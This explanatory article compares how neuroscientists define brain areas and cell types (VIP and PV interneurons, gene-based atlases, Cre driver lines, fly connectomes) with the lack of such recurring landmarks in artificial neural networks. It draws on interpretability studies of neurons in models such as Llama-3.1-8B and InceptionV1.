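# Missing anatomical and cell-type landmarks in artificial neural networks

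## What a landmark is and why brain research depends on it

Neuroscientists divide the brain into parts they can find in every animal of a species. Some are areas, such as the primary visual cortex. Others are cell types, groups of neurons that share gene expression and usually also shape, connections or electrical behaviour. An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the program does its task well. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how these programs reach their outputs, borrowed the words "neuron" and "circuit" from brain research. They could not also borrow areas and cell types, because the neurons of a trained network have no position, ancestry or genes that could be used to draw the boundaries.

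Suppose one researcher wants to know what VIP interneurons do in the mouse visual cortex, and another wants to know what neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a language model (a program that continues text) from Meta.

### The same question in a mouse and in a language model

Interneurons are neurons that act on nearby cells, mostly by inhibiting them. VIP interneurons differ from their neighbours in having an active gene for vasoactive intestinal peptide, a small signalling molecule, so this gene serves as their marker gene. In *VIP interneurons in mouse primary visual cortex selectively enhance responses to weak*, Millman, Ocker and colleagues (2020) studied how these cells respond to faint images, using a line of mice in which cells with an active Vip gene also make an enzyme called Cre. Cre turns on another gene that breeders have added, in this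 case one for a protein that glows more brightly when the cell fires. Experimenters can then identify the VIP cells in any mouse of the line under a microscope, without a theory of what the cells are for.

The mice watched striped patterns drift in eight directions at six levels of contrast, from 5 to 80 per cent. Nearly all the VIP cells responded only below 20 per cent contrast, and only when the stripes moved from front to back or in a neighbouring direction, which is how scenery moves past a running mouse. All three VIP mice showed the same bias. Cells with a different marker, somatostatin (SST), responded most strongly to high contrast.

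Much of what made this result useful came from other laboratories. VIP and SST cells, together with a third class marked by parvalbumin (PV), make up more than 80 per cent of the inhibitory cells in mouse cortex, according to *Paradoxical response reversal of top-down modulation in cortical circuits with three interneuron types*. The same paper reports that switching VIP cells on with light mimics the effect that running has on the visual cortex, and switching them off removes it. In *Different Inhibitory Interneuron Cell Classes Make Distinct Contributions to Visual Contrast Perception*, trained mice could detect a contrast change of about 6 per cent. Activating their VIP cells with light improved detection, while activating PV or SST cells impaired it. *Light Up the Brain*, a review of such methods, describes an experiment that targeted both a brain area and a cell type. The researchers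 stimulated nerve fibres arriving from the cingulate cortex while silencing PV, SST or VIP cells in the visual cortex, one type at a time.

All these groups mean the same cells when they write "VIP", so Millman and colleagues could add their finding about faint stripes to an existing wiring diagram. In that diagram, VIP cells inhibit SST cells, and SST cells inhibit pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. They proposed that VIP cells in this circuit amplify weak signals that matter to a moving animal.

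A researcher who studies neuron 2760 starts with an address, which gives the neuron's layer and its position among the 14,336 neurons in that layer. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, worked out what this neuron does from the text that makes it fire and from its effect on the output. It pushes the model towards the word "John" in a passage about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and also in a passage about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the neuron, of a kind that much of the earlier work relied on, does not mention John.

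The number doesn't help locate a matching neuron in any other model. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues the parts of language models, has an entry for neuron 2760 in layer 6 of GPT-2 small, an older model from OpenAI. One description there is "word parts including numbers, prepositions and elements of measurement". GPT-2 small has only twelve layers, so it has no layer 28 to compare.

### What an artificial network consists of

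An artificial neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Its output, the activation, is a single number. Training adjusts the weights. A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs, and their order within the layer is arbitrary. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Two seeds give two separately trained networks, even if the design and the data are identical.

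Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the bookkeeping for layer i as

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where r is the residual stream, a is the output of the layer's attention block and m is the output of its MLP block. The attention block consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP block is where the neurons are.

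In Llama each neuron has two sets of input weights, a gate g and a second set u. For an input x, a normalised copy of the residual stream, its activation is

h = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

where SiLU is a smooth function that stays near zero for strongly negative inputs, so that the gate is then shut. The neuron adds h × w to the stream, and w is a vector that never changes once training ends. For neuron 2760 the activation is negative whenever the gate is open, so the stream receives a multiple of −w, and it is this reversed vector that favours "John".

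Ablation means switching off part of a network to see what it contributes. Zero ablation sets the part's activation to 0. Mean ablation, which Arora and colleagues mainly use, replaces the activation with its average over a dataset, because setting it to 0 may put the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of neurons in image models that fire for both poetry and dice. The post also cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations of the roughly 307,000 neurons in a GPT-2 model. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of them. According to the superposition hypothesis, polysemantic neurons arise because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping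 directions, so each neuron takes part in many concepts. Whether a neuron appears polysemantic can also depend on whether one examines its inputs or its output. Neuron 2760 responds to hacking software and to scripture, which are unrelated, but its output is the same word in both cases.

### Three tests for a landmark

The VIP researcher has a landmark, which the Llama researcher lacks. A label for part of a network is a landmark if it passes all three tests below. "Landmark" is not a standard term in either field, and the tests are meant only for this comparison.

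- **Readability.** An observer can apply the label without knowing the part's function.
- **Recurrence.** The same label picks out a corresponding part in other individuals.
- **Targeting.** An experimenter can use the label to record from the part, silence it or drive it.

VIP interneurons qualify as a landmark. Gene activity identifies them, every mouse has them, and researchers can target them using Cre mouse lines. These criteria don't guarantee that all VIP cells do the same job, so the stripe experiment was worth running because it could have shown a mixture of functions.

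The address "layer 28, neuron 2760" is readable, and it makes targeting far easier than in any animal, since a line of code can set the neuron's activation to zero. But the same address in another network does not identify a corresponding neuron. A label such as "the John neuron" might in principle carry over to another network, but a researcher can apply it only after finding out what the neuron does, which was the original question. Neurons with matching functions are also uncommon across networks, at least by one measure. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared activations across training seeds and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had a close counterpart.

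Artificial networks do have some coarse landmarks, such as "layer 28" and "the attention block". Researchers can identify them from the design, find them in every network of that design, and easily switch them off. But these landmarks are roughly as informative as "the left half of the cortex", since a researcher who knows that something happens in layer 28 still has 14,336 neurons to search.

Without a label to start from, researchers have to find a group of neurons by analysis, whereas in the mouse they began with the group. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) identifies six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". The neurons are in six different layers, which together hold 86,016 neurons, and have names like L2:5664 and L14:11888. To find this group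 and thousands of others, the researchers scored the influence of neurons on ten million prompts and looked for sets that repeatedly appeared together.

### The case for building tools first

From this contrast one can construct an argument about research strategy.

1. Neuroscientists can begin a project with a question about function, because earlier work fixed a shared set of parts and ways to find them in any animal.
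2. Findings then accumulate, because different laboratories are talking about the same parts.
3. Below the level of layers and blocks, a trained artificial network comes with no such parts.
4. Interpretability researchers must therefore first build tools that supply the parts, and only afterwards can they ask questions as a neuroscientist does.

Parts of this argument have already been published. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) lists "finding a suitable unit of analysis" among the field's technical challenges and notes that neuroscientists refined their own toolkit over several generations. Arora and colleagues state that tracing a circuit requires discrete units. The closest match to step 4 comes from researchers who oppose it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, complain that the prevailing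 approach means that "we first need to transform the model before normal science can begin". Their colleague Cammarata describes the same two options in an essay of October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Researchers can study a network's own neurons and circuits directly, or they can train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to approximate the network in untangled form and study that instead. Cammarata argues for the direct route and estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in one language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) replied that larger models need more neurons per token to keep their predictions intact, although these make up a smaller share of the model's neurons.

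This disagreement is about polysemanticity, a different problem from the lack of landmarks. If Cammarata is right that nearly every neuron has one describable function, researchers could skip separating the concepts mixed together in each neuron, but they would still have to label the neurons from scratch after each training run. Conversely, a tool that separates concepts does not necessarily produce units that recur across networks. Step 4 requires both separated concepts and recurring units, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

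There is also some reason to doubt step 1. He and colleagues point to the worm *C. elegans*, for which biologists have mapped every neuron and connection. The map by itself did not explain how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour. A complete set of labelled parts may be only a starting point for research.

### Olah's reply: everyone can study the same copy

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who helped start circuit-level interpretability, was much more optimistic in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), which lists reasons why artificial networks are easier to study than brains. A researcher can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and return to the same neurons the next day. The researcher can also inspect every connection and its strength, whereas a wiring map of a brain leaves the strengths out, and can easily silence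 a neuron or fix its activation.

Researchers can all study the same individual network, which is the point most relevant to landmarks. A neuroscientist who reports an interesting cell soon loses access to it, because the probe comes out or the animal dies, and colleagues elsewhere can never record from it. Olah's collaborators all worked on the same copy of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and all knew that unit 4c:447 was a car detector. They had thousands of such "footholds", neurons whose behaviour and connections they understood fairly well, and each one made the surrounding network easier to explore.

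If everyone studies the same copy of a network, a neuron's address only has to stay fixed in that copy, which it does, and need not recur in other networks. Researchers still work this way with language models, so one team can build on another's findings about specific neurons without marker genes. Before relying on their scoring method, Shilov and colleagues checked it against a set of arithmetic neurons that another team had already located in Llama-3.1-8B. Their 40 top-ranked neurons included between 61 and 93 per cent of that set, depending on the task.

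Some of the other advantages are weaker now. Olah counted about 1,000 distinct neurons in the early visual stages of InceptionV1, compared with some 150 million in human primary visual cortex, and concluded that people could study all 1,000. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, has more than 450,000. Easy intervention has limits too. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on how the two fields borrow each other's methods, cites results showing that fully explaining a circuit can require a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. It also warns of localisation illusions, in which an intervention ties a function to the wrong part of the network. In the "an" group, removing any one neuron does almost no damage, but removing several at once disrupts the prediction, so an experimenter who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that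 none of them mattered.

Olah has not changed his position. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays? (part 1)* (2026), an attendee's account of the Cosyne neuroscience conference, reports a keynote in which Olah said that language models are easier to study than brains, and that people who cannot work out how language models function probably cannot work out how brains do either. The attendee agreed on the technical points.

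How far footholds can stand in for landmarks depends partly on how long researchers stay with one model. A mouse laboratory can replace its animals and still study the same cell types. When interpretability researchers moved from InceptionV1 to GPT-2 and then to Llama, they could not use the car detector at 4c:447 as a reference point in the new models. Anyone who opens Llama-3.1-8B can find the arithmetic neurons at the same addresses, but those addresses don't help locate counterparts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues chose. Someone would have to search for the counterparts, if there are any.

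## How brain areas and cell types are defined and catalogued

A mouse laboratory can replace its animals and keep studying the same cell types because other researchers have already worked out how to recognise them. They used the appearance of the tissue, where its cells came from in the embryo and, more recently, which genes are active in each cell.

### Areas: from stained slices to scanner maps

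The cerebral cortex is a folded sheet of neurons arranged in layers. The thickness of the layers and the size and density of their cells vary from place to place, and under a microscope some of the changes are abrupt enough to serve as borders. The anatomist Korbinian Brodmann used these borders to divide the human cortex into about 50 numbered areas on a map he published in 1909. *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex* points out that areas 1, 2 and 4 on a current map got their names from Brodmann, although researchers don't always mention this.

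Brodmann examined dead tissue by eye and relied on a single property. In *A multi-modal parcellation of human cerebral cortex*, Glasser, Coalson and colleagues (2016) used brain scans of 449 healthy adults and combined four properties. Architecture meant the thickness of the cortex and its content of myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres. Function meant activity during seven tasks, and connectivity meant which places rise and fall in activity together while a person rests. Topography meant orderly maps inside an area, such as the map of the visual field in visual cortex.

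Each property gives a value f at every point of the cortical surface. The team computed the steepness of that value, |∇f|, which is high wherever the property changes suddenly. A line of high steepness forms a "ridge" and is a candidate border. Nearly all the borders on the final map met four criteria:

- Ridges from at least two independent properties overlap.
- Similar ridges appear in roughly the same place in both hemispheres.
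- The ridges do not follow known scanning artefacts.
- The properties differ robustly and significantly between the two sides.

Two neuroanatomists drew the first version of each border, and an algorithm then adjusted it. They identified 180 areas per hemisphere, of which 83 had appeared in earlier studies and 97 were new. They consider 180 a likely minimum because some of these areas probably contain several smaller areas.

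Area 55b shows how the criteria work. It is a small, lightly myelinated strip between two eye-movement areas that have more myelin, and just in front of the heavily myelinated primary motor cortex, so myelin ridges surround it on three sides. It becomes strongly active when people listen to a story, and the ridge for that task surrounds it completely. Its connections also differ from those of its neighbours. The team took its name from an older map, drawn from stained tissue, which has a lightly myelinated area in about the same place.

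Area 55b also shows that labels of this kind are not fully reliable for an individual. In 89 per cent of the 210 people whose scans went into the map, 55b in the left hemisphere was where the map places it. In nine people it was shifted upwards, and in twelve the two eye-movement areas met in the middle and split it in two. The standard map cannot be stretched to fit those twelve brains. The folds of the cortex don't reliably show where the areas are either, because the two line up poorly outside the early sensory regions.

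To deal with this, Glasser and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise each area from its combination of properties. In 210 new people unrelated to the first group, it detected 96.6 per cent of the areas, including displaced and divided versions of 55b. The lowest rate for any single area was 73 per cent. Exact borders are less reliable. The Dice coefficient measures the overlap of two regions A and B as 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|), where 1 is a perfect match. The average maps of two separate groups of people scored 0.96, but two maps of the same person from separate scanning sessions typically scored 0.72.

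The team drew this map partly from task activity, which is awkward if an area is supposed to be a label that can be read without knowing its function. When they retrained the classifier without any task data, it still found 96.4 per cent of areas in the new group. An observer can therefore find an area in a new brain without testing what it does, even though the team used information about function to define the area originally.

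### Identity before function

An area of adult cortex already has a job. Developmental labels are earlier, since cells acquire them before they have anything to compute.

The nervous system of a vertebrate embryo begins as a tube of dividing cells. Small groups of cells at fixed places release signalling proteins, whose concentration falls with distance from the source. The best-known example is Sonic hedgehog, released along the underside of the tube. Cells at different distances receive different doses and so activate different transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. Some of these factors then keep one another active after the original signal has faded. A cell can therefore pass on a record of its original position to its descendants, which become neurons only later.

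Traces of this system remain in the adult. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, measured gene activity in millions of cells from adult mouse brains. They found Hox genes still active in the medulla, at the base of the brain. *Hoxb2* and *Hoxb3* are active over a broad stretch, *Hoxb4* and *Hoxb5* over a shorter one, and *Hoxb8* only towards the back, matching the order of the genes along the chromosome.

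Neurons that release the same transmitter can differ in which transcription factors are active. Inhibitory neurons in the forebrain share a set that includes *Dlx1*, *Dlx2* and *Arx*. Inhibitory neurons in the midbrain and pons also release GABA, but they use *Gata2*, *Gata3* and *Tal1*. Sorting neurons only by transmitter would therefore group the two populations together.

The fruit fly has the clearest developmental catalogue. About 120 stem cells per hemisphere, called neuroblasts, produce the neurons of its central brain. Each neuroblast has its own combination of active transcription factors and produces its neurons in a fixed order. These usually form two groups, called hemilineages, whose neurons differ in shape and sometimes in transmitter. The neurons of one hemilineage send their fibres into the brain as a single bundle, which a trained observer can recognise in an electron microscope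 image.

Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, used these bundles to assign 88 per cent of central brain neurons to 120 lineages and 183 hemilineages. They found every lineage predicted by earlier work, and one more. The number of neurons in a hemilineage differed by only about 3 per cent between the left and right sides, and the number in one fly closely predicted the number in another (R² = 0.98).

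Mammalian lineages are harder to follow, but catalogues of developing brains have multiplied since late 2025. Nature Asia's *Mapping the developing brain over time* (2025) announced draft atlases for humans and other mammals from the BRAIN Initiative Cell Atlas Network, a consortium with US government funding. *BrainSTEM* merges two datasets into an atlas of 679,666 cells from 39 human donors, covering weeks 3 to 14 after conception. Even at this early stage, cell types have gene signatures specific to their brain region. An image of the developing cortex in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Broad Collaboration Produces High-Resolution Atlas of Developing Human Brain* (2026) shows successive waves of gene activity from stem cell to newborn neuron. The sequence is much the same in mouse, monkey and human. *A consensus atlas of human brain development defines cell type-specific maturation trajectories*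 (Venkatesan, Nano and colleagues, 2026) extends the record across the lifespan.

The Transmitter's *Constellation of studies charts brain development, offers dramatic revision* reports that neuronal subtypes appear at very different times in different regions. A summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, *BRAIN Initiative Team Releases First Cross-Species Developmental Brain Cell Atlases*, adds that many subtypes form after birth and that their maturation is strongly linked to sensory experience, such as vision. A region's broad label is established before its function, but some of the finer labels seem to develop along with that function.

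### From a piece of tissue to a list of types

Biologists define most current cell types using single-cell RNA sequencing. Active genes produce RNA copies called transcripts, so counting a cell's transcripts shows which genes it is using. Yao and colleagues applied the method to the whole adult mouse brain and described each step in enough detail to follow.

The researchers began by separating the brain cells of 317 mice. They cut the brains into slices 350 micrometres thick, dissected out known regions, softened the pieces with an enzyme for half an hour, and drew them repeatedly through ever narrower pipettes until the cells came loose. This procedure destroys most information about where a cell was, apart from the region its piece came from. Tough cells were also more likely to survive, while large ones, such as the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, often broke.

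A machine then enclosed single cells in droplets and tagged the RNA in each droplet with a unique barcode. After sequencing, the team used the barcodes to match each transcript to its cell, producing a table with a row for each cell, a column for each gene and a transcript count in each entry. They collected data from about 7 million cells, equal to about 5 per cent of the cells in one mouse brain. Many rows were unusable because the cell had leaked or shared a droplet with another. Quality checks removed 43 per cent of the cells sequenced with the newer of two kits and 29 per cent of the rest, and about 4 million cells remained after all later rounds of cleaning.

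Thousands of gene counts per cell are hard to work with, and most genes vary little or add noise. So the software picked the genes that varied most and applied principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few combined scores. Each cell became a point in a space with far fewer dimensions, where cells with similar gene activity lie close together.

To find groups, the software listed the nearest neighbours of every cell and scored each pair of cells a and b by how many neighbours they had in common:

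J(a,b) = |N(a) ∩ N(b)| / |N(a) ∪ N(b)|

where N(a) is the set of a's nearest neighbours. J is 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 if they have no cell in common. A standard method, the Leiden algorithm, then looked for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. The software repeated the whole process inside each group, and inside the groups it found there, until no further split passed a test.

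The test decides what counts as a type, so its details matter. Two clusters stayed separate only if at least eight genes told them apart in a nearly on-or-off fashion. For the newer kit, such a gene had to be active in at least half the cells of one cluster, differ at least twofold in average activity, and satisfy

(p₁ − p₂) / p₁ > 0.7

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of cells in the two clusters in which the gene is active. A gene active in 50 per cent of one cluster would have to be active in less than 15 per cent of the other. These are sensible thresholds, but somebody chose them. When the results for some hindbrain neurons and for astrocytes (a kind of support cell) looked too coarse, the team relaxed the test for those cells and got more clusters.

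They ended with 5,322 clusters, too many to handle as a flat list. To build a hierarchy, they grouped the clusters by the average activity of 534 transcription factor genes, because this gave groups that agreed better with known lineages and locations than the full gene set did. The algorithm returned 48 groups at one setting and 240 at another. The researchers inspected these and used their own judgement to merge some and split others, arriving at 34 classes and 338 subclasses. A similar step inside each subclass gave 1,201 supertypes.

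The team then selected marker genes by taking, for every pair of clusters, up to 20 of the genes that best separated them in each direction. This produced a pooled list of 8,460 genes. Any one gene separates only some of the pairs, so identifying a cluster nearly always requires a combination of genes.

The last step was to locate the cell types in intact tissue. In 2006 the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, released a map of where more than 20,000 genes are active in the mouse brain, which had required a separate experiment for each gene. *Brain Spatial Genomics Atlases* describes a faster method, MERFISH, introduced in 2015. It gives each kind of RNA a barcode that appears under the microscope as a pattern of light and dark over several rounds of imaging, so a few rounds can distinguish hundreds of genes. Yao and colleagues chose 500 genes, imaged 59 slices of one mouse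 brain and matched each of about 4.3 million cells to the most similar cluster. In a test on the sequenced cells, those 500 genes identified the right subclass 97 per cent of the time and the right cluster 77 per cent of the time, so individual cells can easily be assigned to the wrong cluster. The subclass locations largely agreed with those in a separate set of brains from the laboratory behind *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023).

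### What the mouse atlas found

Every subclass turned out to have its own pattern of locations, and each neuronal subclass kept to a particular brain region. That is good evidence that the groups are real, because the clustering used gene counts and knew nothing about position. (The researchers did look at position when they adjusted the hierarchy by hand, so the evidence is a little less independent for the upper levels.)

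The labels are also consistent across animals and conditions. An average cluster contains cells from 19 mice, although 23 clusters contain cells from fewer than four. Only 26 clusters differ markedly between males and females. A cell's gene activity changes over the day without moving the cell to another type. About 1.1 million cells came from mice in the dark phase of their day, when most body-clock genes are more active, and in practically every subclass these cells were mixed with cells from the light phase.

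Yao and colleagues also tested which genes carry the most information about cell type. A classifier that used all 8,460 markers assigned cells to the right subclass with an accuracy of 0.98. Accuracy was 0.94 with only the 534 transcription factors, 0.90 with the 541 genes that the team classed as functional, and 0.75 with 534 markers picked at random. These results are weak evidence that identity lies in the developmental control genes rather than in the cell's working machinery, because the transcription factors were only slightly more accurate than the functional genes, and the subclasses were built from those same transcription factors, which biased the test in their favor.

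The team does not regard every cluster as a true cell type and expects to revise the scheme. Separately, researchers disagree about whether cell types have sharp boundaries and how well a cell's type predicts its function.

### The human brain and the atlases of 2026

Kimberly Siletti and colleagues published the human counterpart in 2023. They sequenced RNA from cell nuclei, which survive in frozen tissue better than whole cells do. The Allen Institute's *Human brain taxonomy of cell types* reports more than three million nuclei, about two thirds of them from neurons, grouped into 31 superclusters, 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. The groups largely follow developmental origin, according to the institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy*.

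Nearly all the tissue came from three men. Scientific American lists 106 sampling locations in their brains and one piece of motor cortex from a woman. Three people are enough to show that a cell type exists, but far too few to show that everyone has it in similar amounts. The Transmitter's *Vast diversity of human brain cell types revealed* mentions other studies that compared cell composition using samples from 75 people. In a plot by Johansen and colleagues in Technology Networks' *World-First Human Brain Atlas Reveals New Cell Types*, inhibitory neurons look much the same across donors, while excitatory neurons vary more.

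The newest large atlas appeared on 12 November 2026 and covers the basal ganglia, deep brain structures important for movement. The Transmitter's *New BRAIN Initiative phase spawns basal ganglia ‘parts’* (2026) describes 61 consensus cell groups, identified from 1.8 million cell nuclei from humans, macaques and marmosets. Peter Strick, a neurobiologist who did not take part, compared the result to the parts list that comes with a kit. More than 50 institutions contributed, according to the Allen Institute's *Scientists create landmark cellular atlas*, and the data are open. Although 61 is far fewer than 3,313, these groups are in some ways more useful because the project has a standard naming system and researchers can look for the same group in monkeys, which they can record from, and in people, whom they can't.

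All these catalogues are based on gene activity. *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities* (Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues, 2026) estimates how densely each type occurs across the mouse brain and links the types to shape and electrical behaviour, which biologists also use to classify neurons. Existing atlases had not combined this information.

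### The fly and the worm

Researchers can list every neuron in a small brain. FlyWire is a wiring map, or connectome, of one adult female fruit fly's brain, traced from electron microscope images. It has 139,255 neurons. Schlegel and colleagues sorted 96 per cent of them into 8,453 types by shape and connections, without gene data.

An earlier connectome, the hemibrain, covered about half the brain of another fly, and its makers had proposed 5,235 cell types based on shape. Schlegel and colleagues first tried to find those types in FlyWire. They estimate that 99 per cent of hemibrain neurons have a very similar counterpart there, but they recovered only 56 per cent of the types unchanged and another 13 per cent after merging or splitting. They could not reliably find the remaining third, partly because the edge of the hemibrain cuts through some neurons. In most cases, though, they think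 the specialists who examined a single brain had mistaken the quirks of one fly for differences between types.

"Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila" redefines a cell type as a group of neurons that each resemble a group in a second brain more closely than they resemble anything else in their own. To apply this definition, the paper pools neurons from three hemispheres, two from FlyWire and one from the hemibrain, and looks for the smallest clusters that contain neurons from all three in roughly equal numbers. The hemibrain type AOTU063, for example, has six neurons in each hemisphere, all of the same shape. These neurons fall into two groups by their connections, and each group has the same number of neurons from every hemisphere, so the type should be split.

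Recurrence is usually checked after a type is defined, but here it is part of the definition, so nobody can define a type from one animal. However, about 3,200 of the new types in the central brain come from regions that only FlyWire covers, where the researchers could compare only the left and right sides of the same fly. In a trial on regions where a third hemisphere was available, 70 per cent of types defined this way survived with minor edits.

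Among the fly cell types matched across the two brains, 59 per cent consist of a single neuron per hemisphere, so the type label is practically a name for one cell. In the nematode *C. elegans*, biologists group the 302 neurons into 118 types and also give each neuron its own name. AVAL and AVAR, for example, are the left and right members of a pair. The embryo's cells divide in virtually the same sequence in every worm, so a researcher who reads about AVAL can find the same neuron in another worm. Later connectomes and gene data have supported the 118 types.

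Even in an insect such as the fly, this regularity has limits. Kenyon cells, the neurons that store memories of smells, are about 30 per cent more numerous in the FlyWire brain than in the hemibrain. Connections also vary, especially weak ones. A connection of more than ten synapses from one cell type to another in one hemisphere has a better than 90 per cent chance of appearing in the other hemispheres, but a connection of one synapse in the hemibrain appears in a given FlyWire hemisphere only 42 per cent of the time.

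### How a marker becomes a tool

A catalogue lists the genes active in each cell type. To do an experiment, a researcher has to use that information to get physical access to living cells.

Every gene has regulatory sequences, stretches of DNA that control which cells it is active in. Geneticists can insert the gene for Cre, an enzyme that cuts and rejoins DNA, next to a marker gene so that the same sequences control both. Mice with this insertion form a driver line, a strain that makes Cre in the cells where the marker is active. A second strain carries a useful gene, such as one for a fluorescent protein, behind a stretch of DNA that blocks it and has a short Cre target site at each end. In the offspring of the two strains, Cre cuts out the block and the useful gene becomes active, but only in cells where the marker is active. One drawback is that the cut is permanent, so a cell in which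 the marker was active only briefly in the embryo stays labelled for life.

Yao and colleagues needed such mice to make their atlas. They wanted mostly neurons, so 279 of their 317 mice had Cre under the control of *Snap25*, a gene active in neurons generally, and Cre switched on a red fluorescent protein. A sorting machine then picked the red cells out of the suspension, about 30,000 in ten minutes. For inhibitory neurons in a few regions, they used ten mice with Cre under the control of *Gad2* or *Slc32a1*. *epDevAtlas* used similarly labelled young mice to count *Gad2* cells across the brain.

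The same switch can control behaviour. For example, a researcher can test whether PV interneurons, the inhibitory cells marked by parvalbumin, affect what a mouse sees. The researcher takes mice with Cre in their PV cells and injects the visual cortex with a harmless virus that carries the gene for channelrhodopsin in a form that needs Cre to work. Channelrhodopsin is a protein from algae that lets positive ions into a cell when blue light falls on it. The virus enters many kinds of cell around the injection site, but only the PV cells make the channel, so it is limited to one cell type in one brain area. Light through an optical fibre then makes the PV cells fire, and they inhibit the pyramidal cells around them.

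In *Different Inhibitory Interneuron Cell Classes Make Distinct Contributions to Visual Contrast Perception*, activating PV cells made mice worse at detecting changes in contrast, while activating VIP cells made them better. The experiment needed both labelled types to rule out distraction from light in the brain, which could explain the PV result alone but not effects in opposite directions.

Breeding takes time and is rarely practical in monkeys. A newer method uses an enhancer, a short regulatory sequence, that is active in only one cell type. Researchers put the enhancer into the virus, where it directly controls the channel gene, so the virus works in an ordinary animal without Cre.

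### Areas, lineages and types against the three tests

Brain areas recur reliably across people, with 96.6 per cent detected in new people, and are fairly easy to identify with the necessary scans. They can't be located from the brain's folds alone, and a standard coordinate sometimes falls in the neighbouring area, as with area 55b. Targeting an area is easy in animals, where a needle or an electrode can reach a chosen place, but it is imprecise because every area contains many types of cell and a needle alone can't target just one type.

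Lineage comes closest to a label that is independent of function, because a neuron is born before it has any activity. In flies, lineages recur very regularly and can still be identified in the adult by their fibre bundles. In adult mammals, a neuron's ancestry isn't visible, so researchers infer it from transcription factors. In practice, a mammalian lineage label is therefore another description of gene activity.

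Cell types pass all three tests at the level of broad groups such as VIP or PV cells. Researchers can identify a cell's type with RNA sequencing or a labelled mouse, without a theory of what the cell does. The same types recur in new data, and matching them is routine. Any laboratory can upload its gene counts to the Allen Institute's *MapMyCells* web service and get back the atlas name of each cell.

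Clusters at the finest level of the catalogues are hard to target individually. A Cre line usually targets cells that express one particular gene, and one gene is rarely specific to one cluster. In the mouse atlas, for example, *Foxp2* is active in 1,340 of the 5,322 clusters, across 27 of the 34 classes. Experimenters can narrow the target by combining two genes, or a gene and an injection site, but they cannot yet switch many of the clusters on or off alone, even though they know each one's name, location and list of genes.

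## How well areas and cell types predict what neurons do

The finest clusters in the mouse atlas are hard to target one at a time, and some may not be separate types. If two neighbouring types differ only gradually, a cell's label is less informative than the catalogue makes it appear. Even when types are clearly distinct, two cells with the same label may do different things.

### Clear families, blurred types

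In *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex*, Scala, Kobak and colleagues (2020) checked whether neurons with similar gene activity also have similar shapes and electrical behaviour. Their method, Patch-seq, measures all three in the same cell. A researcher attaches a glass pipette to a neuron in a slice of living brain, injects pulses of current and records how the neuron fires. Meanwhile, a stain spreads from the pipette into the cell's branches and reveals their shape. Finally, the researcher sucks out some of the cell's contents and sequences the RNA. The team analysed 1,227 neurons, covering 77 of the 90 types in a gene-based catalogue of mouse motor cortex neurons.

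Broad families such as PV, SST and VIP cells differed clearly in how they fired and, to a lesser degree, in shape. Within a family, there were few gaps between types. Among VIP cells, for example, the membrane time constant (a measure of how slowly a cell's voltage responds to input) fell gradually from one side of the family to the other, across several supposed types. For 200 pairs of types from the same family, the difference in gene activity correlated with the difference in electrical behaviour (r = 0.60). The fine labels are therefore informative, but more as positions along a gradient than as separate categories.

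Some types, such as the chandelier cells in the PV family, were uniform and did not blur into their neighbours. But one type lay between the SST and PV families in both its gene activity and its firing, so even the families are not completely separate. Scala and colleagues compare the whole arrangement to a banana tree, which has a few big leaves, rather than an olive tree, which has many small ones. They concede that technical problems with Patch-seq may account for some of the variation within types. But noise alone would not make electrical behaviour change in step with gene activity.

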